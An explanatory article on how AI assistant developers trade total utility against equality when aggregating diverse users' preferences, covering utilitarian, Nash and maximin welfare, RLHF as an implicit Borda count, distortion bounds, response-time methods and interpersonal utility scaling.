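# Trade-offs between total utility and equality when AI systems aggregate many people's preferences

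## What has to be decided when one assistant serves many people

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a single model that a great many people use. Its developer gives it one set of default behaviours, which determine how much detail it offers, when it refuses a request and how it handles a contested political question. Users want different things, so any set of defaults will suit some of them better than others. The developer can aim for the largest total benefit, summed across all users, or try to ensure that nobody does very badly, which often means accepting a smaller total.

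The conflict is old in welfare economics and in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, but its application to AI assistants is recent. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers already face the standard questions of social choice, such as whose preferences to collect and how to combine them, and that ad hoc answers risk serving whole groups badly.

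### A running example and the basic terms

Suppose that three equally large groups of people, A, B and C, ask an assistant about their health, and its developer is choosing between three policies. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Policy 1 answers in brief technical language, which suits A and B but which C mostly can't follow. Policy 2 answers in plain language and then adds the technical detail. Policy 3 explains every term before using it, which C likes slightly more than policy 2 but A and B find slow.

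A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for one person, judged by that person's own preferences unless the text says otherwise. For instance, each member of C has a utility of 1 under policy 1 and 5 under policy 2. The table assumes that members of the same group have the same utility under each policy and that everyone's utility is measured on the same scale.

| | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Minimum |
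|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 5 |
| Policy 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 16.5 | about 166 | 5.5 |

A *welfare function* is a rule that combines everyone's utilities into one number, which is used to rank the options. The last three columns show three such rules, and a different policy ranks first under each.

The *utilitarian sum* adds up the utilities and ignores how they are distributed. Policy 1 ranks highest by this measure, with a sum of 19. Where groups differ in size, each group's utility is weighted by its share of the population. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines utilitarian welfare this way for many types of people who use one algorithm. The paper adds a separate requirement, *uplift*, which a system meets only if every type of person does better with it than alone. If members of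 C could reach a utility of 2 without any assistant, policy 1 would fail this requirement despite having the largest sum.

*Maximin* ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person or group, so it favours policy 3, where the minimum is 5.5. *Nash welfare* multiplies everyone's utilities together and favours policy 2, where the product is 180. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but with one person in each half the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the first response. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines Nash welfare using the average logarithm of utility, which gives the same ranking and only works if every utility is above zero.

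It helps to look at what each step towards equality costs. Moving from policy 1 to policy 2 takes 3 from A and 3 from B and gives 4 to C, so A and B together lose 1.5 for every unit that C gains. Moving on to policy 3 costs them 2 for every unit. *Inequality aversion* is the amount of total utility that a rule will give up for a more equal spread. The utilitarian sum has none of it and maximin has as much as possible, while Nash welfare lies in between, accepting the first step and not the second. (A family of rules with one adjustable parameter, the power mean, fills in the rest of the range.)

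So far, the result of each policy has been certain. A *lottery* is an option with several possible outcomes whose probabilities are known. Assistants often offer lotteries, because a language model normally samples its response at random. A person's *expected utility* is the average of their utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For example, a response worth 8 half the time and 2 the other half has an expected utility of 5.

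A designer who evaluates a lottery over policies has to decide whether to compare people's expected utilities or their utilities in each possible outcome. Suppose policy 1 has two variants that leave A or B behind instead of C, and a developer picks one of the three versions at random, once, for everybody. Each group then has a two-in-three chance of 9 and a one-in-three chance of 1, for an expected utility of about 6.3. Judging the lottery *ex ante* means comparing each person's expected utility before the uncertainty resolves. By that measure the groups are equal, and the worst-off has 6.3, more than the 5.5 under policy 3. Judging it *ex post* means assessing the spread of utilities in each possible outcome and then averaging over outcomes. By that measure the lottery does worse, because some group ends up with 1 in every outcome. A designer who applies maximin ex ante will therefore choose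 the lottery, and one who applies it ex post will choose policy 3. The lottery's utilitarian sum is 19 under both methods.

### Why training on pooled feedback is already a way of aggregating

Developers can train an assistant without writing down a welfare function. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant to score highly on a model of human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential version that turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

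They first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. The researchers split every ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

The second stage is the *reward model*, which learns from the comparisons to give any response a single score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores r to people's choices:

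probability of preferring response y to response z = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

When two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring response is chosen in 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the last stage, policy optimisation, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn high scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as:

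maximise: average score − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring responses. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score).

The aggregation happens in the middle stage, because a single score per response has to represent everyone's opinion. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers originally designed RLHF for one person's feedback, but developers nearly always apply it to data from many labellers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and they acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences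 of "a specific group of people" rather than to human values in general. The standard reward model has no input for who is judging, so it treats a difference in values the same way as an accidental misclick.

In an idealised case, fitting scores to people's comparisons of responses amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins. Halpern and colleagues set out this result for unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

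In the running example, if labellers are drawn equally from the three groups and each chooses whatever is better for their own group, A and B rank the policies 1, 2, 3, and C ranks them 3, 2, 1. Answers in the style of policy 1 then win two thirds of their comparisons, those in the style of policy 2 win half, and those in the style of policy 3 win a third. The best-fitting scores are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. If the starting model gives all three kinds of answer equally often and β is 10, the finished assistant gives policy 1 answers about 99% of the time, although a third of the labellers rank them last.

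That is the utilitarian choice only by luck. If A and B each got a utility of 6.1 from policy 1 instead of 9, its sum would drop to 13.2, the lowest of the three. Training would still produce the same assistant, because every comparison would come out the same: comparisons record which option somebody prefers, but not by how much. The Borda count tends to reward broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, as Halpern and colleagues note, but that doesn't help C when the other two groups want the same thing.

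A developer could also apply rules other than the Borda count to such data. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs each produce a different winner from the same ballots. Small technical choices can also change the rule. Some developers reduce the labels for each pair of responses to a majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues observe that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

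The Borda result has two caveats. First, a real reward model scores all responses with one shared set of parameters, so it only approximates the ideal case. Researchers have proved that such models can rank one response above another even when every labeller prefers the second. Second, labellers usually judge helpfulness or harmlessness, not their own welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the pooled scores may therefore be several steps removed from anybody's utility. The developer is still aggregating in both cases, but it is harder to say what is being aggregated.

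Newer training methods do not avoid the issue either. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. But An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the training loss as a "hidden ballot" with or without a reward model, because it still compresses conflicting judgments into one policy. A developer can also replace many of the human comparisons with written principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses its principles directly in training, including to rank responses. Somebody must then choose the principles and decide which takes priority when two conflict, which is much the same problem as reconciling people's conflicting judgments.

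### When the choice of rule matters

If everyone ranked the options alike, the sum, the product and the minimum would all favour the same one, and for many requests people's rankings are nearly alike. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of a series of prompts on value-laden subjects. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by the company's written rules. This figure measures agreement with the model's reading of the rules, not agreement among the participants. Disagreements with the model clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concluded that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

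Defaults matter because people leave most of their preferences unstated. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model an assistant that has to fill in a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an email should be formal, for users of two opposite types. Guessing the larger type's preferences maximises average utility. If there are ten features, 80% of users belong to the larger type, and each preference has a 10% chance of departing from its type, an assistant that asks nothing will on average get nine features right for a majority user and one for a minority user. Asking questions would narrow the gap but take some of the user's time.

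The trade-off matters more when an assistant decides whether to refuse a request. If it cannot tell a nurse from somebody planning harm, it has to treat the same message from either in the same way, and the people who benefit from an answer are often not the ones it might harm. In the constitution it published in 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and to weigh the probability and severity of a harm, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are against the benefits of answering. This is a trade-off between people, though the constitution does not call it one and leaves it to judgment rather than a formula.

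Information about public affairs is another case because it affects more people than the one who asked. According to the same document, Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. An answer that pleases each reader might still leave the public worse informed.

The conflict is unavoidable when resources are limited, because a donor heart can go to only one patient. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one way to combine stakeholders' views about allocation: scale each person's weights on the relevant criteria to a common length, average them, and use the average as the objective. The paper shows that this is equivalent to maximising the utilitarian sum. A designer who takes this average has therefore chosen the first of the three rules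 above, along with a particular scale for comparing people, even though averaging may look like a neutral technical step.

Elsewhere, giving different groups different answers can make the problem much smaller. An assistant that knew which group it was talking to could follow policy 1 with A and B and policy 3 with C, giving utilities of 9, 9 and 5.5. Their sum, 23.5, and their product, 445.5, would be higher than in any row of the table, and their minimum would equal the highest minimum in the table, that of policy 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that where a system has little effect on outsiders, little is lost if each party runs its own, and that disagreement becomes dangerous mainly where one party's system substantially harms others.

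It is less clear how far this goes in practice. Personalisation requires information that the assistant may lack, especially at the start of a conversation. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that personalisation narrows what people read and reinforces their existing views. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems can divide people needlessly and may conflict with one another, and that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody. Even a personalised assistant has some limits that apply to every user, and those limits need a common rule.

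### The decisions, in order

Halpern and colleagues describe alignment from human feedback as a sequence of design choices in which the early ones limit the later ones. For example, a developer who has collected only pairwise comparisons cannot later multiply people's utilities. A designer who wants to settle the trade-off deliberately faces the decisions in roughly this order.

1. Which behaviours need a common answer? Whatever can safely vary from user to user should come out of the problem first.
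2. Whose utilities count? They may include people who never use the assistant but have to live with its effects. Since nobody can ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for choosing representative citizens' assemblies. The designer must also decide whether to compare individuals or groups, since a group's average can hide a member who does very badly.
3. What does utility measure, and on what common scale? Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which reveals something about their enjoyment and very little about whether they think the model should do it.
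4. Which welfare function should rank the options, and how much total utility is it worth giving up for those who do worst?
5. When outcomes are uncertain, should the rule apply to people's chances or to the results?
6. Who sets the degree of inequality aversion? The designer can fix it directly or try to infer it from the judgments of the people affected.
7. How will training put the rule into effect? The formula inside the training procedure need not be the same as the goal it serves, and with imperfect data a different formula may come closer to that goal.
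8. What would show that it worked? A reward model with the right properties can still produce a policy without them, so the test has to measure what each group gets from the finished assistant.

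## Measuring what each person gains and loses

The sum, Nash welfare and maximin all start from a table of utilities, which developers rarely have. Instead, they have a large set of comparisons, usually anonymous, in which somebody marked one response as better than another. Developers can learn less about people's gains and losses from these comparisons than it may seem, although some of the missing information is easy to collect.

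### What a reward model's score measures

Training a reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption means choosing the scores r that make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible. Every recorded comparison adds the following amount:

log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

This loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it keeps growing as the rejected response outscores the preferred one by a wider margin.

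The loss shows why, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the scores follow the Borda count. At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative for the score of response y to zero gives this condition:

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z

Here z is a random draw from the responses that labellers compared. The right-hand side is the *Borda score* of y, its average share of wins. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and increases with it, so r and the Borda score must rank responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

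A high win rate does not imply a large benefit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 0.1 in utility from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 5. Mentioning the grant would raise average utility by 0.92, yet the answer without it wins 80% of comparisons. The utilitarian sum favours including the information, as does maximin if the low-income students are the worst-off, but the Borda score favours leaving it out.

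Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people reported their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression on the pooled reports would recover the average. Problems arise when each judgment records only which option the person preferred.

A Borda score also depends on which alternatives are in the data. If 60% of people prefer response X to response Y, X has the higher score. Adding a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse than Y raises Y's average share of wins from 40% to 70%, because Y always beats the paraphrase. X still wins 60%, so Y now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often produce such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide which responses count as close.

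### What one comparison per person leaves out

People's choices are not perfectly consistent, and the inconsistency gives some information about how strongly they prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more strongly people prefer a response, the more reliably they choose it. Pooled win rates therefore reflect strength of preference, but once a choice is nearly certain, a stronger preference barely changes them.

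In the running example, suppose everyone chooses between the answers of policies 1 and 2 with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own utilities. Members of A and B, who get 3 more from policy 1, choose it 95% of the time. Members of C, who get 4 more from policy 2, choose policy 1 only 2% of the time. Overall, policy 1 wins 64.1% of comparisons. If the gaps were about 3.2 for A and B and 8 for C, policy 1 would still win 64.1%, but policy 2, rather than policy 1, would have the higher total utility. More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish these two cases. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises whenever the link between utility gaps and choice probabilities is not linear.

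For a designer who cares about equality, there is a further difficulty. Suppose that people split evenly between two responses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce this result:

- everyone answers at random, with no stable leaning either way;
- half the people always prefer one response and half always prefer the other;
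- everyone would have declined to choose, but the form forced them to.

Anonymous forced choices provably cannot distinguish between people who answer at random, people who firmly disagree with each other, and people who are undecided. A developer who could tell them apart might average out the random answers, personalise where people disagree, and ask the undecided a further question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labellers' answers often express no genuine preference. If so, methods for balancing diverse preferences would often be balancing preferences that don't exist.

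*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* gives a geometric example in which comparisons between answers don't reveal how to avoid leaving some people badly off. Translated roughly into everyday preferences, it involves two possible populations. In the first, half the people want formal answers, half want casual ones, and nobody minds about length. In the second, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody minds about tone. If people choose at random when they have no preference, every possible comparison splits evenly in both populations. A designer who wants to leave nobody badly off should choose a neutral tone for the first population and a medium length for the second, but can't tell from the comparisons which population it is. This doesn't matter to a utilitarian, because every answer has the same average utility in both populations.

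The same paper proves that one comparison per person can be enough to maximise the sum, under different assumptions from those in the 64.1% example. The paper treats each response as a list of numerical features and each person as a list of weights on those features. A person's utility from a response is the weighted total of its features. The developer can choose comparisons that vary the features in any direction. Each person answers one random comparison, and the developer averages the feature differences that people favour. By symmetry, each person's expected contribution points in the direction of their own weights, so the average reveals the population's average weights. The number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

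The paper also assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude, so someone who cares a great deal about the assistant's answers counts as much as someone who hardly cares. This assumption, rather than the comparisons, determines how much each person is taken to care.

### Asking each person a little more

The simplest improvement is to record who is answering. With enough varied comparisons from one person, a developer can work out that person's weights directly. But Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of features, which makes this approach impractical for a realistic reward model. A developer can more easily record which group each person belongs to and fit a separate model for each group, although this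 treats all disagreement within a group as noise.

Repeating a few questions also helps distinguish a firmly divided population from one that answers at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals half the variance in how people lean. (A lean runs from −1 for always choosing one response to 1 for always choosing the other.) In the firmly divided population, two random people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference is 0.5. In the population that answers at random, both kinds of disagreement occur half the time, so the difference is zero. Adding a "no preference" button then shows how many people are undecided.

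In a test on three kinds of simulated questions with matched win rates, a rule for deciding whether to average, personalise or ask again did little better than chance when it had only forced choices. It reliably recovered all three answers only when questions were repeated and respondents could also abstain. But neither addition measures how much a person stands to gain, because someone can prefer X to Y every time and hardly care which they get.

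Under the assumptions of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, asking each person to make two different comparisons also reveals the variance of utilities for any response, because the developer can see which preferences occur together in the same person. That is enough to compute a welfare function equal to the average utility minus α times the standard deviation. In the running example, policy 1 scores highest if α is below about 0.2, policy 2 if it is between about 0.2 and 0.35, and policy 3 if it is higher.

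In principle, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences, and with it any welfare function. However, the paper's upper bound on the number of people needed to estimate the third moment, which captures how lopsided the distribution is, grows with the eleventh power of the number of features. If each person answers three comparisons instead of two, the bound grows with the square. Better methods may lower the bound for two comparisons, but for now the result mainly shows that two comparisons per person contain enough information.

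A single question about strength of preference can replace the second comparison. The paper models a labeller who says whether they prefer one response to another by more than some threshold, and proves that for almost any threshold these answers also reveal the whole distribution. Many preference datasets already include such ratings. The proof assumes "strongly prefer" means the same thing to everyone, which is doubtful across cultures and perhaps even within an office. The question also gives people a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that labellers can already gain from misreporting under the Borda count.

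Another option is to offer people three responses, such as a long, a medium and a short answer, and ask which is best. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half the people want long answers and half want short ones, with a utility gap of 3 between each answer and the next, the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model gives the long and short answers about 48% each and the medium one 5%. If people had compared the answers in pairs instead, every comparison would have split evenly in both populations.

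Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses per person can identify the full distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted total of known features, that those features vary enough in every direction, that the responses people see are unrelated to their preferences, and that extreme preferences are not too common. They also tested a method that sorts users into types and trains a model for each, using one choice from each simulated user. The users had three personality types, two of them exact opposites. For each of the opposite types, the best model predicted preferences with 58% accuracy using three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% using pairs. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so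 three-way choices closed only a small part of the gap.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that utility depends on known features. It models people's utilities for a set of responses as a bell-shaped distribution and shows that correlations, such as whether people who like one response also tend to like another, can be learned from best-of-three choices but not from pairs. These correlations matter for equality because they help to show whether the same people lose out repeatedly or different people lose each time. The paper also points out that adding the same amount to a person's utility for every option changes none of their choices. Choice data of any kind therefore cannot distinguish somebody who is badly off whatever the assistant does from somebody who is well off.

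### Using response times

*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) builds on the observation that people usually decide faster when they have a clear preference than when they are indifferent. Recording how long each person takes to choose could therefore show how much is at stake for them, without any extra questions.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person's evidence starts at zero and fluctuates at random while drifting towards the better response, at a speed equal to the gap in utility. The person chooses one response if the evidence first reaches b, and the other if it first reaches −b. If we ignore how long people take to answer, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

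The method gives each answer a weight, which is larger for quicker answers and positive or negative depending on which response the person chose. The weights are defined so that their average equals the population's average gap in utility, however much people differ. This works even if every labeller is anonymous and answers only once. The developer doesn't know the boundary b but can estimate it from the quickest answers.

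The paper's formula is meant to give only the average gap, which is enough for the utilitarian sum. But the formula holds for any population, so a developer who knows which answers came from A, B and C could apply it to each group separately and get each group's average gap. Those averages would allow comparisons of gains and losses between groups, though not within them.

In simulations, more data eventually stopped reducing the usual method's error, but the error kept falling when response times were included. Another test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. It measured how closely the estimated weights matched the average of the participants' individual weights, with 1 being a perfect match. The usual method already scored about 0.993, and adding response times raised this to about 0.998. Nobody has yet shown a comparable gain for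 judgments of an assistant's answers, where people spend most of the time reading. The model can allow for reading time, but it has to separate that from the time spent deciding.

The other main assumption is that everyone has the same boundary. A cautious person has a wider one, meaning they wait for more evidence before choosing. This makes their choices slower, which looks like a weak preference in timing data, and more consistent, which looks like a strong preference in ordinary choice data.

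### How much total utility a method can lose

*Distortion* measures how much total utility a method could lose when comparisons cannot identify the best response for certain. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable total utility to the total that the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest total, while a method with a distortion of 4 might achieve only a quarter of it.

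*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) derived bounds for the standard methods, which Halpern and colleagues set out. The bounds assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying the gap in utility by a number η. A higher η means more consistent choices. An η of 1 gives the ordinary formula. With an η of 5, someone who gets a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another chooses the better one 99% of the time.

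With one comparison per person, every possible method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

as Echenique and colleagues quote the result. This comes to 1.08 when η is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10. Collecting comparisons from more people does not lower it. It may seem odd that more consistent choices make the guarantee worse, but a person who always picks the better response gives no hint of how much better it is.

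RLHF does worse than this limit. For large η, and without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². *Nash learning from human feedback* matches the limit, with a distortion of about η/2. It skips the reward model's single score and looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of the chance that a random person prefers π's response to π′'s

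Developers approximate Nash learning by training a model against copies of itself. If one response beats every other by majority vote, Nash learning always gives that response. If majorities run in a circle, it chooses randomly among the responses in the circle. For example, if A ranked the three policies 1, 2, 3, B ranked them 2, 3, 1 and C ranked them 3, 1, 2, each policy would lose to another by two to one, and Nash learning would use each a third of the time. Its guarantee still holds with the penalty for drifting, but only in comparison with policies that drift no further.

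Distortion concerns only total utility, so a method can have the lowest possible distortion and still leave a minority with very little. In the original example, policy 1 beats both alternatives by two to one, so Nash learning selects it and C stays at 1. Nash learning takes its name from John Nash's equilibrium for games and is unrelated to Nash welfare, which is named after his solution for bargaining.

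The bounds also hold only for the type of information assumed. Under the model of Echenique and colleagues, adding response times reduces the distortion to 1 as data accumulate. If that model is even roughly right, recording response times may increase total utility more than applying a better training method to the same comparisons.

### Putting different people on one scale

Even a developer with perfect data on what each person prefers, and how strongly relative to their other preferences, still has to decide how one person's units of utility compare with another's. In the running example, the developer could multiply all of C's utilities by three.

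| | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 243 | 3 |
| Policy 2 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 540 | 6 |
| Policy 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 27.5 | about 499 | 5.5 |

Tripling C's utilities doesn't change the order in which C ranks the policies, and the step from policy 1 to policy 2 is still eight times as large for C as the step from policy 2 to policy 3. But maximizing the sum now selects policy 3 instead of policy 1, and maximin selects policy 2 instead of policy 3. Nash welfare still selects policy 2, because every product triples.

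However, adding a constant to one person's utilities can change the Nash welfare ranking. If C's original utilities all go up by 10, the products become 891, 540 and about 469, and policy 1 comes first. Maximin also switches to policy 1, because A and B are now the worst-off. The sum still favours policy 1, because every total rises by 10.

The three rules therefore need different information. The utilitarian sum requires comparable units, so that a gain of 1 means the same for everybody, but it doesn't matter who is better off to begin with. Maximin requires comparable levels, so that the developer can tell who is worst off. Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person, but no common unit. Echenique and colleagues connect this with voting theory, where the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They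 explain that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers later traced the difficulty to the assumption that utilities are only rankings and cannot be compared between people. Allowing some comparison makes rules such as the utilitarian sum possible.

People's choices alone don't show how one person's gains and losses compare with another's, so developers normalise, adjusting everyone's utilities to a common standard. The table below shows the effect of some common adjustments on the original example. To calculate the gain over having no assistant, we assume that A and B could reach 4 by themselves and C could reach 2.

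| Adjustment | What it assumes | Sum favours | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The numbers are already comparable | Policy 1 | Policy 3 |
| Each person's worst option is 0 and best is 1 | Everyone has the same amount at stake | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| Each person's utilities have mean 0 and equal variance | Everyone cares equally about the options overall | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| Gain over having no assistant | Everyone's situation without it is a fair starting point | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
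| Shortfall from each person's best option | Everyone has an equal claim to their own favourite | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |

All four adjustments change the result of maximin because they compare each person with their own reference point. The rule then depends on how much people gain or lose rather than on how well off they are. As a result, a group that does badly under every policy may look no worse off than anyone else. This may be acceptable if the aim is to share an assistant's benefits fairly, but not if the aim is to help the people who have least.

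Another weakness of the adjustments that fix everyone's range or variance is that they depend on the list of options. Suppose the developer adds a useless policy 4, worth 1 to everybody. A and B now have a range from 1 to 9, so policy 2 is no longer so close to the bottom of their range. On the 0-to-1 scale, the total for policy 2 rises from 1.17 to 2.14 while policy 1 stays at 2, so adding an option that nobody would choose changes the winner. Measuring each person's gain or shortfall avoids this problem unless the new option is somebody's favourite, but it doesn't settle what unit to use for each person, so tripling C's utilities would still change the result.

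The methods described earlier all make some such adjustment, which is easy to overlook. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* gives everyone a weight vector of the same length. The distortion bounds cap everyone's utility at 1. A standard reward model has one noise level for all labellers, so it treats equally consistent choices as evidence of equal stakes. Choices between gambles would give each person's utilities a firmer unit, but that unit would also reflect the person's attitude to risk and would still not be comparable between people.

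A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring something that already has a shared unit. In the health example, it could test whether people understood the answer or record how long they needed to find out what to do. A person may still value an answer for reasons that no test captures, and ten minutes may matter far more to one reader than to another. But the developer can use these measures to tell whether C can't understand the answers under policy 1 or only finds them a little dry.

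Otherwise, it is sensible to check whether any plausible scale for C's utilities would change the decision. If C's utilities are multiplied by a factor k, the sum is highest for policy 1 when k is below 1.5, policy 2 when k is between 1.5 and 2, and policy 3 when k is above 2. Maximin selects policy 3 when k is below 1.1, policy 2 when k is between 1.1 and 6, and policy 1 when k is above 6. Raising k moves the two rules in opposite directions because it makes C's gains count for more in the sum but also makes C better off relative to A and B.

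## Choosing how much extra weight the worse-off receive

Once everyone's utilities are on one scale, the designer still has to decide how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone who is badly off. The sum, Nash welfare and maximin belong to one family of rules, which also includes intermediate rules. To set risk aside for now, assume that each policy's results are certain. Assume also that the utilities in the original example are comparable: 9, 9 and 1 under policy 1; 6, 6 and 5 under policy 2; and 5.5 for everyone under policy 3.

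### The power mean

For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the power mean is

M_p = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula raises each utility to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, it gives the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as Nash welfare. Lowering p further gives the smallest utilities more influence, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the minimum matters. If groups differ in size, each group's weight in the average is its share of the population instead of 1/n.

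| p | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 6.33 | 5.67 | 5.5 | Policy 1 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 4.33 | 5.65 | 5.5 | Policy 2 |
| −1 | 2.45 | 5.63 | 5.5 | Policy 2 |
| towards −∞ (maximin) | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | Policy 3 |

As p falls, C's utility of 1 lowers policy 1's score, while policy 3 scores 5.5 at every p because everyone gets the same utility. The choice switches from policy 1 to policy 2 when p falls to about 0.6, and from policy 2 to policy 3 at about −6.6.

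Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives this family from a list of conditions on how a rule should behave. Five of them are standard in welfare economics:

- An option gets better if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- Swapping two people's utilities changes nothing.
- Very small changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking.
- People who get the same utility from both options don't affect which of the two is better.
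- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number leaves the ranking as it was.

A theorem by the economists Gérard Debreu and William Gorman shows that any rule that meets all five conditions ranks options exactly as some power mean does. Cousins adds two conditions that fix the units of the score without affecting the ranking. Under one more condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, provided that no utility is lost and the gap between them shrinks. This rules out values of p above 1, which would reward inequality.

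A designer could reasonably reject either of the last two conditions in the list. The fifth implies that a gap between 1 and 2 is as serious, in proportion, as a gap between 100 and 200. Somebody who thinks that only the size of the gap matters might prefer the Kolm rule, which Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, set beside the power mean:

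(1/q) × log(average of exp(q × u)), with q below zero

Adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes the Kolm ranking, but multiplying everyone's utility by the same number can. In the running example, the Kolm ranking favours policy 2 when q is between about −0.09 and −1.4. Rejecting the fourth condition allows rules that weight people by rank.

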